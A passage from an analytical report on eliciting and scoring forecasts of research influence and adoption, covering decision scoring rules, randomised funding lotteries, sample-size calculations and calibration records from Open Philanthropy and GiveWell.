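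The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm devised the original version of this example in 2010 and proved that the problem is general. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), they showed that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts when a decision-maker relies on one forecaster and always takes the option that looks best.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish two ways such forecasts can be correct. They are *observationally correct* if they are right about every option the decision-maker might take after seeing them, and *counterfactually correct* if they are right about the options that now have no chance. The dishonest forecaster's 25% for B is observationally correct, but the 20% for A is counterfactually wrong. Ordinary scores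 can't detect counterfactual errors, yet an error in either branch is equally harmful to a funder who wants to know the difference between the two.

Boeken and colleagues also show that forecasts of this kind are reliable only if they affect the outcome solely through the decision. If developers read a published forecast of 31% and try the tool because experts expect it to succeed, the forecast has changed the probability it was meant to estimate. Keeping the forecasts private until the deadline would prevent this.

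### Random choice and weighted scores

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) presents a two-part remedy. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being taken, and divides the score for the option taken by the probability of taking it. Both parts are necessary. If an option has no chance of being taken, two forecasters who disagree only about that option will expect the same score from any given report, so no rule can make honesty strictly best for both.

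Suppose the funder chooses the proposal with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The chosen proposal's Brier score gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, if it had the higher forecast and 1/0.1, or 10, if it had the lower one. Each weight cancels the probability of that choice, so the expected total is the sum of the expected Brier scores for A and B. Honest forecasts have an expected total of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Reporting 20% for A worsens the expected total to 0.34 + 0.1875 = 0.5275, whichever proposal has the higher forecast, so the forecaster no longer benefits from lying.

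Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

The same method works when the choice is between funding one proposal and not funding it. If a fair coin decides, both branches have a probability of one half and a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. Suppose a forecaster gives Transluce's probabilities, 31% with funding and 21% without. If the coin favours funding and nobody adopts, the score is 2 × 0.31² = 0.19. If the coin goes against funding and somebody adopts anyway, it is 2 × 0.79² = 1.25. If the forecasts are right, the expected score is

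0.5 × 2 × (0.31 × 0.69) + 0.5 × 2 × (0.21 × 0.79) = 0.38,

the same as if the funder could observe and score both branches.

The funder can also use the weight to estimate from outcomes how much funding changes the probability of adoption. Each project scores +2 if it is adopted with funding, −2 if it is adopted without funding and 0 if it is not adopted. The expected score is 0.5 × 2 × 0.31 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.21 = 0.10, which equals the true difference of 10 percentage points. Any one project's score is a very noisy estimate, so the funder has to average over many projects.

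With a fair coin, the weights are equal and don't affect how forecasters rank. They matter when the odds are uneven, and extreme odds give the unlikely branch a very large weight. If a funder supports a proposal with 99% probability, the unfunded branch has a weight of 100, and a 10% forecast followed by an adoption there would score 81. Paying forecasters by such a rule is risky. Chen, Kash and colleagues proved in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that a decision-maker's potential payments have no upper limit if the chance of some option can come arbitrarily close to zero.

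Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random, and may not know the exact probability with which they would take it. The discussion of the forum post *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* includes a less demanding version for markets, in which every bet is cancelled unless a 20-sided die lands on one particular number. A funder could likewise make 95% of its decisions in the usual way, make the rest at random, and score forecasts only on the random ones.

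Two other remedies let the funder take the best-looking option every time. Hudson scores two forecasters against each other, so neither gains by steering the funder towards an easily predicted proposal, because that helps the rival just as much. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, propose paying an expert with a share in the project's success, so that the expert wants the funder to choose well. These methods are useful for picking a proposal, but their main versions give no strict incentive to be accurate about the rejected option, so they are less suitable for measuring the difference between options.

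Chen and colleagues assume that forecasters don't care which option the decision-maker takes, but a forecaster employed by the nonprofit does, and might accept a worse score in exchange for a grant. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) treats a proper score corrupted by a stake in the decision as the central difficulty in this area. A lottery with odds fixed in advance removes the temptation to misreport, because no forecast can change the draw.

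### Designs that funders and researchers could use

Researchers have already used forecasts to guide real decisions. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) used a market to select which experiments to repeat. To measure how research affects adoption, a funder also needs to make some of its choices at random.

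Funders lose the least by choosing at random when reviewers can't separate the proposals. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 45. Reviewers agree on 30 to support and 40 to reject, and the funder draws lots to choose 15 of the remaining 30. Before the draw, forecasters estimate the probability of adoption with and without the research for each of these 30. The question writer must also define a "similar technique" for every proposal beforehand, because a team that loses the draw may never produce a technique to compare others with. The resolver should search equally hard for adoptions related to winners and losers, preferably without knowing which proposals won.

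A lottery like this measures the effect of money on borderline proposals but not on the 30 best ones. Some losers will also find money elsewhere. If half of them do, and adoption follows 31% of winning proposals and 21% of losing ones, the funder can divide the 10-point difference by the 50-point gap in funding. The result, 20 points, is the average effect of the money on projects that had no other source. This assumes that winning affects adoption only through the money, which would be wrong if the grant's prestige also attracted users.

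Researchers with finished work can randomise its release date instead. A nonprofit with 20 tools could draw lots to release ten now and ten in a year. Just before the second release, it could compare developers' use of tools like those in each group. This measures the effect of a year's head start, so it is a better test of acceleration than of but-for influence. The comparison would show no effect if developers needed 18 months to install a tool. Holding back a useful safety tool may also do harm, and another group could publish a similar one first.

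When research is already public, its authors can randomise which companies they brief. They could take 200 smaller AI companies that might use the nonprofit's screen and offer a presentation and technical help to 100 chosen at random. The other 100 can still read the paper, so the comparison measures the effect of the briefing, not the effect of the research. Five frontier developers are too few to test a single paper this way. A group of nonprofits could randomise separately for each of 60 papers, giving 300 paper-developer pairs, but these would not be independent, because a developer that dislikes outside ideas would affect 60 of them.

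### When the comparison group learns anyway

These designs work best when one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. AI developers read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so what one company learns in a briefing can reach its rivals within months. Suppose 31% of briefed developers adopt an idea, and 21% of the others would adopt it if they heard nothing. If half of the others learn as much secondhand as they would have from a briefing, the unbriefed group's adoption rate rises to 26%. The measured difference then falls from 10 points to 5, and it understates the briefing's effect more as the idea spreads further.

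Spillovers cause a different problem when two proposals are for similar techniques. Suppose one wins the lottery, the other loses, and a developer adopts the winner's screen. If the outcome is use of any similar screen, both proposals count as adopted, and the measured difference is zero even if the grant made the adoption possible. If the outcome is use of each project's own screen, the developer may otherwise have used the loser's, in which case the difference exaggerates the gain.

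Funders can reduce both problems by randomising whole groups, such as all the proposals on data filtering or all the companies that regularly exchange staff. But outcomes within a group tend to be alike, so each extra member adds less information. With *m* members per group and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, which is 1.8 for groups of five and a correlation of 0.2.

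### How many projects a test needs

Suppose a funder wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If adoption rates are p₁ with funding and p₀ without it, the approximate number of projects needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

For 31% and 21%, this is 7.84 × 0.3798 / 0.01 = 298, or about 300 projects with funding and 300 without. The table applies the formula to differences as large as some that FutureSearch forecast, and to the briefing example with spillovers.

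| Example | Rate without | Rate with | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 39% | 70% | About 37 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | 11% | 27% | About 90 |
| Transluce | 21% | 31% | About 300 |
| Briefing with spillovers | 26% | 31% | About 1,250 |
| Tarbell Center | 78% | 81% | About 2,800 |

A lottery among FutureSearch's own 18 projects would put nine in each group. The standard error of the measured difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 23 points, but the average difference in the forecasts is only 14 points, so funding could easily appear to reduce uptake.

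The 18 projects sought an average of about $877,000. At that price, 300 grants would cost $263 million, and the funder would also need 300 comparable proposals to turn down. If the forecasts made before the lottery explain 20% of the variation in adoption, adjusting for them reduces the number needed in each group from 300 to about 240. Briefings are much cheaper than grants, so several research teams could plausibly run a test of that size together, as long as the organisations they study seldom talk to one another.

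## What a small number of resolved forecasts can teach

Few funders could run a lottery with hundreds of projects. Most can check their own past forecasts, but they have too few of those as well. Published records from two funders show that learning from such checks is hard even with hundreds of forecasts.

### What two funders found

By March 2022, staff at Open Philanthropy had made 2,850 predictions about their grants and scored 743 of them as true or false. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too. The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

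Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, splits that score into three parts:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

The first part measures miscalibration, and 0.004 means a typical gap of about 6 percentage points between the stated probability and the frequency. The second credits the forecasts for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and could have been as high as 0.25. The third reflects how unpredictable the events were, since about half came true. Open Philanthropy's forecasts were therefore close to calibrated but not very informative. Prieto also saw no sign that they became more accurate over time.

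The clearest exception to the good calibration was at the top of the scale. The next table gives Open Philanthropy's counts for forecasts above 50%, grouped into bins. Each bin includes its upper limit, so a forecast of exactly 90% belongs to the second-highest bin.

| Stated probability | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 86 | 44 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 | 29 | 69% |
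| 80–90% | 34 | 7 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 | 3 | 63% |

The finding that staff were overconfident above 90% rests on eight predictions. If these had all been made at 95% and were calibrated, the chance of three or more misses would have been only 0.6%. At 91%, the chance would have been 2.9%, and at 99%, about 0.005%. A few misses can therefore be strong evidence against extreme forecasts.

Two things weaken this evidence. First, even if all ten bins were calibrated, there would be a nearly 6% chance that at least one would produce a result as unlikely as 0.6%. Second, the staff scored their own predictions. If one of the three misses was borderline and a more lenient scorer had marked it true, the probability of the result would have been 5.7% instead of 0.6%.

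Even if the overconfidence was real, nobody can tell from eight cases how large it was. Open Philanthropy's method for showing uncertainty gives a 90% interval of 34% to 83% for the true success rate in that bin. A staff member who felt 95% sure could reasonably conclude that 95% was too high, but wouldn't know whether to say 80% or 60% instead.

The 70–80% bin is harder to judge, although it has 94 predictions. If they averaged 75%, the expected number of successes was 70.5, and the actual 65 was well within the range of chance. If most of them were exactly 80%, which is plausible because staff favoured round numbers, the expected number was about 75, and 65 would be surprising.

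The charity evaluator GiveWell, which directs money mainly to health programmes in poor countries, has a smaller record. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Staff were mildly overconfident: unlikely events happened slightly more often than they predicted, and likely ones slightly less often. Among forecasts of 10–20%, for example, the average was 17%, but 25% of the events happened. GiveWell also found that it and its grantees often underestimated how long things would take.

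Neither funder appears to have published a newer calibration analysis, although GiveWell planned to do one every year. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, closed its fund for forecasting projects in March 2026, but its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants.

GiveWell has since published detailed reviews of individual grants, which it calls lookbacks. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* reports that GiveWell's estimate of the deaths averted by one vaccination grant rose from 4,300 to 7,900, while its estimate for a vitamin A grant fell from 2,200 to 450. Two errors in opposite directions provide little evidence about whether GiveWell is generally too optimistic, but in each review GiveWell identified which assumptions had been wrong.

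Neither record tests forecasts of influence. Open Philanthropy's staff mostly predicted whether events would happen, and the funder acknowledges it might never know whether a grant caused a grantee's success.

### What FutureSearch's 18 outcomes could show

FutureSearch forecast the chance of uptake for each of 18 AI safety projects, assuming a donor gives nothing. The forecasts average 33%. If they are calibrated, the expected number of successes is 5.9, the sum of the probabilities. If the outcomes are also independent, the variance is 3.39, the sum of *p*(1 − *p*), so the standard deviation is 1.8. Anything from about 2 to 10 successes would be consistent with calibrated forecasts.

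Very bad forecasts could also produce a result in that range. If every true probability were half of what FutureSearch stated, the expected number of successes would be about 3. The chance of getting fewer than 2 would be only 17%, so the error would usually go unnoticed.

FutureSearch published 54 forecasts, but they can't produce 54 outcomes, because each project will receive only one level of funding.

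### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster says 70% every time, but the events happen 60% of the time. If *p₀* is the stated probability and *p₁* the true one, the number of independent forecasts needed for an 80% chance of detecting the error, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is about

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

A forecaster needs 172 resolved forecasts to distinguish a true probability of 70% from one of 60%, assuming every verdict is correct. If the resolver instead has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, a true probability of 70% produces a yes verdict 45% of the time, and one of 60% produces a yes 40% of the time. The gap to detect shrinks from 10 points to 5, so the forecaster needs about 770 forecasts.

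| Stated | True | Forecasts needed if verdicts are correct | Forecasts needed with those error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 172 | 770 |
| 70% | 50% | 44 | 190 |
| 70% | 40% | 20 | 83 |
| 90% | 80% | 86 | 780 |
| 90% | 60% | 12 | 86 |

When verdicts are correct, overconfidence is easier to detect in 90% forecasts than in 70% forecasts, because a calibrated forecaster would seldom miss at 90%. Unreliable verdicts remove that advantage, because a resolver who overlooks 40% of real influence will record many misses even for a calibrated forecaster.

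Comparing two forecasters also takes many questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 different questions to distinguish consistent accuracy from a few lucky guesses. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulates a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, and rivals whose forecasts contain random errors. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in accuracy was statistically significant less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, the worst rival beat the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time, and a rival with half as much random error won about 24% of the time.

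Forecasters on other topics can get far more resolved questions than anyone has about whether research influenced AI developers. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,417 questions about past events for testing AI forecasters. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.004 in the Brier score, which is the penalty for being about 6 percentage points off on every question.

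### When outcomes move together

The numbers above assume that outcomes are independent. FutureSearch's probably aren't, because several depend on whether developers and governments overcome their reluctance to credit outside work. Several projects could succeed together if a new disclosure rule ended that reluctance, or fail together if developers became more secretive.

A correlation of just 0.1 between every pair of outcomes would raise the standard deviation of the number of successes from 1.8 to 3.0. Anything from 0 to about 12 successes would then be unsurprising, and the 18 forecasts would be about as informative as seven independent ones.

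More forecasts of the same kind may not help much. If their correlation is ρ, *n* forecasts provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where the divisor is the factor used earlier for groups of similar proposals. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand forecasts would provide less information than ten independent ones. A forecaster learns more from a question about a new set of developers than from another question about the same five.

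Ignoring the correlation also makes good forecasters look bad. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) studies a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions with known answers. In simulations with 30 questions whose outcomes were related, a standard calibration test wrongly rejected 27.8% of calibrated experts instead of the intended 5%. A test that allowed perfectly for the dependence avoided these false rejections, but it detected a moderately biased expert only 26% of the time, compared with 54% when the questions were unrelated.

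### Late and missing results

A forecaster who makes ten adoption forecasts a year would need more than 17 years to make 172 of them, and would then have to wait for the last ones to resolve. By then, developers' habits of reading and crediting outside research would probably have changed.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to avoid such a wait by looking for old forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which, Muehlhauser points out, could mean access for thousands of people or for billions. "Use" of a technique is vague in the same way. Other forecasts were precise, but nobody had kept reliable figures to check them against.

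Scoring forecasts before their deadlines is misleading, because a question about adoption can resolve yes as soon as a developer adopts the research but can't resolve no until the deadline. Suppose a calibrated forecaster makes 20 two-year forecasts, all at 50%, and half of the eventual adoptions happen in the first year. After a year, about five forecasts will probably have resolved yes and none will have resolved no, so the forecaster will look much too cautious. Waiting until a whole group of forecasts has passed its deadlines and scoring them together avoids this problem. Open Philanthropy had the same problem with 57 predictions that could resolve yes but never no, because they had no end date.

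Some results never arrive. When Open Philanthropy counted 743 true or false predictions, another 602 were due but had neither answer. For 487 of them, the score was overdue. Staff had marked the other 115 "not assessed", because the criteria were vague, checking would take too long, or a condition had not been met. Of the predictions with answers, 51% came true. Depending on what happened in the other 602 cases, the share for all the predictions that were due could be anywhere from 28% to 73%. (Those limits are too wide to be realistic, and some of the 115 have no true answer, but they show how much is missing.)

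It is hard to guess which way the missing results would push the average. Most of Open Philanthropy's overdue predictions belonged to active grants that it might renew, and those grants may have gone better than most. At GiveWell, one missing result may have been a failure. In January 2022, GiveWell gave a 60% probability that by April 2023 it would still rate a chlorine dispenser programme above a certain level of cost-effectiveness. It had too little new data to update its analysis by then, so it did not score the forecast. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* later reported that about a third as many people used the dispensers as GiveWell had estimated, and that GiveWell did not renew the funding.

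Outsiders could score the forecasts more even-handedly, but Prieto doubts this would be easy. Grant details are confidential, outsiders would need long conversations with staff to understand them, and repeated requests for information could annoy grantees. Annoying a developer would be more serious for an adoption forecaster who needs its cooperation.

### Why calibration charts exaggerate small errors

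A calibration chart compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. People often summarize the chart by averaging the sizes of the gaps or their squares. This average is biased upwards because chance produces gaps in both directions, and they can't cancel when only their sizes count. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) simulates perfectly calibrated models and finds that this kind of measure still shows an error.

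For squared gaps, the size of the bias is easy to calculate. If every forecast in a bin states the same probability *p* and is calibrated, the expected squared calibration error over *N* forecasts is

(1/N) × the sum of p(1 − p) over the bins in use.

Even perfectly calibrated forecasts will show some calibration error by chance. With ten bins centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the expected error is the sum of p(1 − p) across the bins, which is 1.675, divided by the number of forecasts. For Open Philanthropy's 743 forecasts, this is 0.0023, so chance alone could account for more than half of the measured calibration error of 0.004. Subtracting it reduces the typical gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency from about 6 percentage points to about 4.

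The bias is much worse for one person. A calibrated forecaster with ten forecasts, two each at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, has an expected squared calibration error of 0.85/10 = 0.085, or a typical gap of 29 points. Putting all ten into one bin reduces the typical gap to about 13 points but hides any difference between high and low forecasts.

This bias is larger for forecasters who stay near 50% than for those who make confident forecasts, because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) finds a related effect in image classifiers and other models. Among models that are right at least half the time, the bias shrinks as accuracy rises. Two perfectly calibrated forecasters can therefore have different measured calibration errors if their questions differ in difficulty.

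One way to avoid the upward bias is to estimate a correction from some of the forecasts and test it on the rest. *V-ECE* (2026) uses this approach. On average, a poorly estimated correction can only lower the measured error. But splitting ten resolved forecasts leaves about five to estimate the correction and five to test it, which is too few for either.

### Pooling forecasters

If five people each have ten resolved cases, they have 50 in total. If all 50 forecasts were 70%, that would be enough to detect a true rate of about 51%, which none of the five could do reliably alone.

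Pooling in this way assumes that everyone makes the same kind of mistake. If one person's forecasts are 10 points too high and another's are 10 points too low, their combined record can look perfect. Open Philanthropy reports that calibration varied a lot among its staff and suggests that staff members check their own or their team's record before adjusting their forecasts.

Forecasters can err in different directions on different kinds of question. In a forecasting tournament on AI, Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of publications. A single correction based on all the questions would have made some of the forecasts worse.

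Pooling forecasts also works only if it adds new outcomes, because ten people who forecast the same adoption still have only one outcome to learn from. AI forecasters are easy to add, but their errors may be similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three language models with the combined human forecasts on Metaculus and found that all three were overconfident between 30% and 70%, while the human forecasts were close to calibrated.

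Funders who pool forecasts about influence also assume that their resolvers make similar errors. If one funder's panel reads developers' records and another searches only for citations, "yes" means different things in the shared record. Funders could more safely pool forecasts of whether developers adopt a technique at all, because those are easier to resolve in the same way.

### Partial pooling

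A forecaster with ten resolved cases can still learn from them by using *partial pooling*, which combines the forecaster's own record with a group's and gives the personal record more weight as it grows.

Suppose a forecaster has made ten forecasts at 70% and four came true. In Open Philanthropy's record, 66% of forecasts in the 60–70% bin came true. If the forecaster treats that 66% as being worth 40 cases, the combined estimate is

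(0.66 × 40 + 4) / (40 + 10) = 61%.

Next time, the forecaster would say about 61% instead of 70%. If they relied only on the ten cases, they would say 40%, a far larger change than ten cases can justify.

Treating the group's record as 40 cases assumes that forecasters' success rates vary with a standard deviation of about 7 points. If they vary more than that, the group's record should count for less. Treating it as 20 cases would give 57%, and 100 cases would give 64%. With many forecasters, an analyst can estimate the right weight from the data, but with two or three it is mostly a guess.

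The method also assumes that the forecaster's questions resemble the group's. Open Philanthropy's staff predicted things like whether a grantee would hire people or publish papers, so their 66% is a reasonable starting point for forecasts about a grantee's milestones. It is a much worse starting point for the probability that a developer used a paper and didn't invent the same thing, because almost none of their predictions depended on independent invention.

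### Questions that resolve sooner

A forecaster can break a long-term question into steps, some of which resolve earlier. For each paper, they could ask whether anyone at a developer will contact its authors within three months, whether a developer will test the method within a year, whether that developer will use the method in a product by the deadline, and whether the paper contributed to that use.

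Suppose the forecaster does this for 40 papers. If developers email the researchers about 24 of them, test 12 of those methods and use six, the forecaster gets 82 answers instead of 40, and the first 40 arrive within three months. This count ignores developers that skip a step. But only six of the answers are about influence, so the forecaster could become good at predicting emails without learning how often developers would have invented the method themselves.

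Early questions are most informative when the early event is necessary for the later one. A developer that never saw the paper or anything based on it can't have used it, so learning to predict which developers read which papers helps with forecasting influence. The citations and upvotes in Geodesic's markets are less useful, because a developer can use a paper that has few of either.

Breaking a question into sub-questions may also improve the forecast. When Bosse and colleagues had AI forecasters work through sub-questions first, their Brier score on a set of general questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The benefit came from more thorough research and didn't depend on any sub-question resolving early.

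### Practice on other topics

The quickest way to collect outcomes is to forecast questions on other subjects. FutureSearch is confident in its grant forecasts because its forecaster has done well on thousands of other questions. GiveWell set up a staff tournament on elections, Olympic medals and whether celebrity couples would stay together.

Some of what people learn from resolved forecasts should carry over to other subjects. Someone whose 90% forecasts about elections come true 70% of the time is probably overconfident elsewhere too. Open Philanthropy reports that Muehlhauser suspects people can become calibrated through reflection and training, simply by recognising the limits of what they know. But telling likely events from unlikely ones takes research on the subject, and Open Philanthropy's staff spent only seconds or minutes on most of their forecasts.

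Practice on elections can't teach a forecaster how many teams are working on data screens, how often developers credit outsiders or how a panel treats thin evidence. Most practice questions also resolve quickly. Muehlhauser notes that questions in the Good Judgment Project mostly had horizons of one to six months, and *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found few public records of scored forecasts beyond about a year. Open Philanthropy's longer forecasts were about as accurate as its shorter ones, but it suspects that staff may have chosen easier questions for the longer forecasts.

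Practice on past adoptions would be closer to the real task. An organiser could take papers from several years ago, give forecasters only what was public at the time, and ask which methods developers later used. The answers would be available immediately. The organiser would have to exclude people who already knew what happened and language models whose training data included the answers. If the organiser also wanted to ask whether a paper influenced the developers, they would still have to investigate each adoption.

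### What to change after ten cases

Ten forecasts can reveal only very large errors. If a forecaster assigns a 70% chance to each of ten outcomes and is calibrated, four or more will come true 99% of the time. But if the true chance is 50%, four or more will still come true 83% of the time. A forecaster with six successes out of ten has no reason to change anything, and a funder has no reason to prefer that forecaster to a colleague with five.

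Misses on extreme forecasts deserve more attention than misses on moderate ones. One miss among ten forecasts of 95% is unremarkable, because a calibrated forecaster has a 40% chance of at least one. But a calibrated forecaster has less than a 1% chance of missing two out of three, so a forecaster who does should stop making 95% forecasts for a while.

Keeping every forecast between 10% and 90% limits the damage from overconfidence and does little harm when a more extreme forecast would have been right. Saying 90% when the truth is 97% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.07² = 0.005, while saying 97% when the truth is 75% worsens it by 0.22² = 0.048, ten times as much. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that among the winning AI entrants in one survey, limiting extreme forecasts was the practice most strongly associated with doing better. This is only a correlation, but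 a forecaster can try the practice without a long record. The same review recommends Platt scaling, which adjusts every forecast using two numbers fitted to past results, but ten results are too few to fit them reliably.

Forecasters can also fix problems unrelated to their probabilities. If three of ten questions had no clear answer, better resolution criteria would help more than any recalibration. If adoptions keep happening a few months after the deadline, the forecaster should allow more time, as GiveWell concluded about its own timelines. The record should include annulled and unscored forecasts, with reasons, so readers can see what the scores leave out.

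Adoption and influence need separate records. If developers adopted four of the ten techniques, the forecaster has ten outcomes for adoption but only four for influence, and the panel may have been unsure about some of those four.

With so few cases, the reasons for an error are more informative than the number of errors. GiveWell lowered its estimate for the vitamin A grant partly because more children would have received the supplements without the campaigns than it had assumed. That is the same kind of mistake as underestimating independent invention, and GiveWell found it by examining one grant closely. GiveWell also reviewed a programme that advised Tanzania's government on treating pneumonia. The share of clinics stocking the recommended drug rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government had already been working towards that. To judge what the advice had added, GiveWell checked whether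 stocks of that drug had grown faster than stocks of medicines the programme did not target.

An adoption forecaster can prepare for this kind of review by writing down the assumptions behind each forecast, including the chance that the developer's own staff would invent the method in time. Suppose the forecaster put that chance at 30% for each of the four adopted techniques, and the panel found that an in-house team would have invented all four before the deadline. If the cases were independent, the forecaster's estimates implied a less than 1% chance of this result, so the forecaster should assume in-house invention is more likely in future. If all four adoptions were at the same developer, the forecaster should raise the estimate mainly for that developer.
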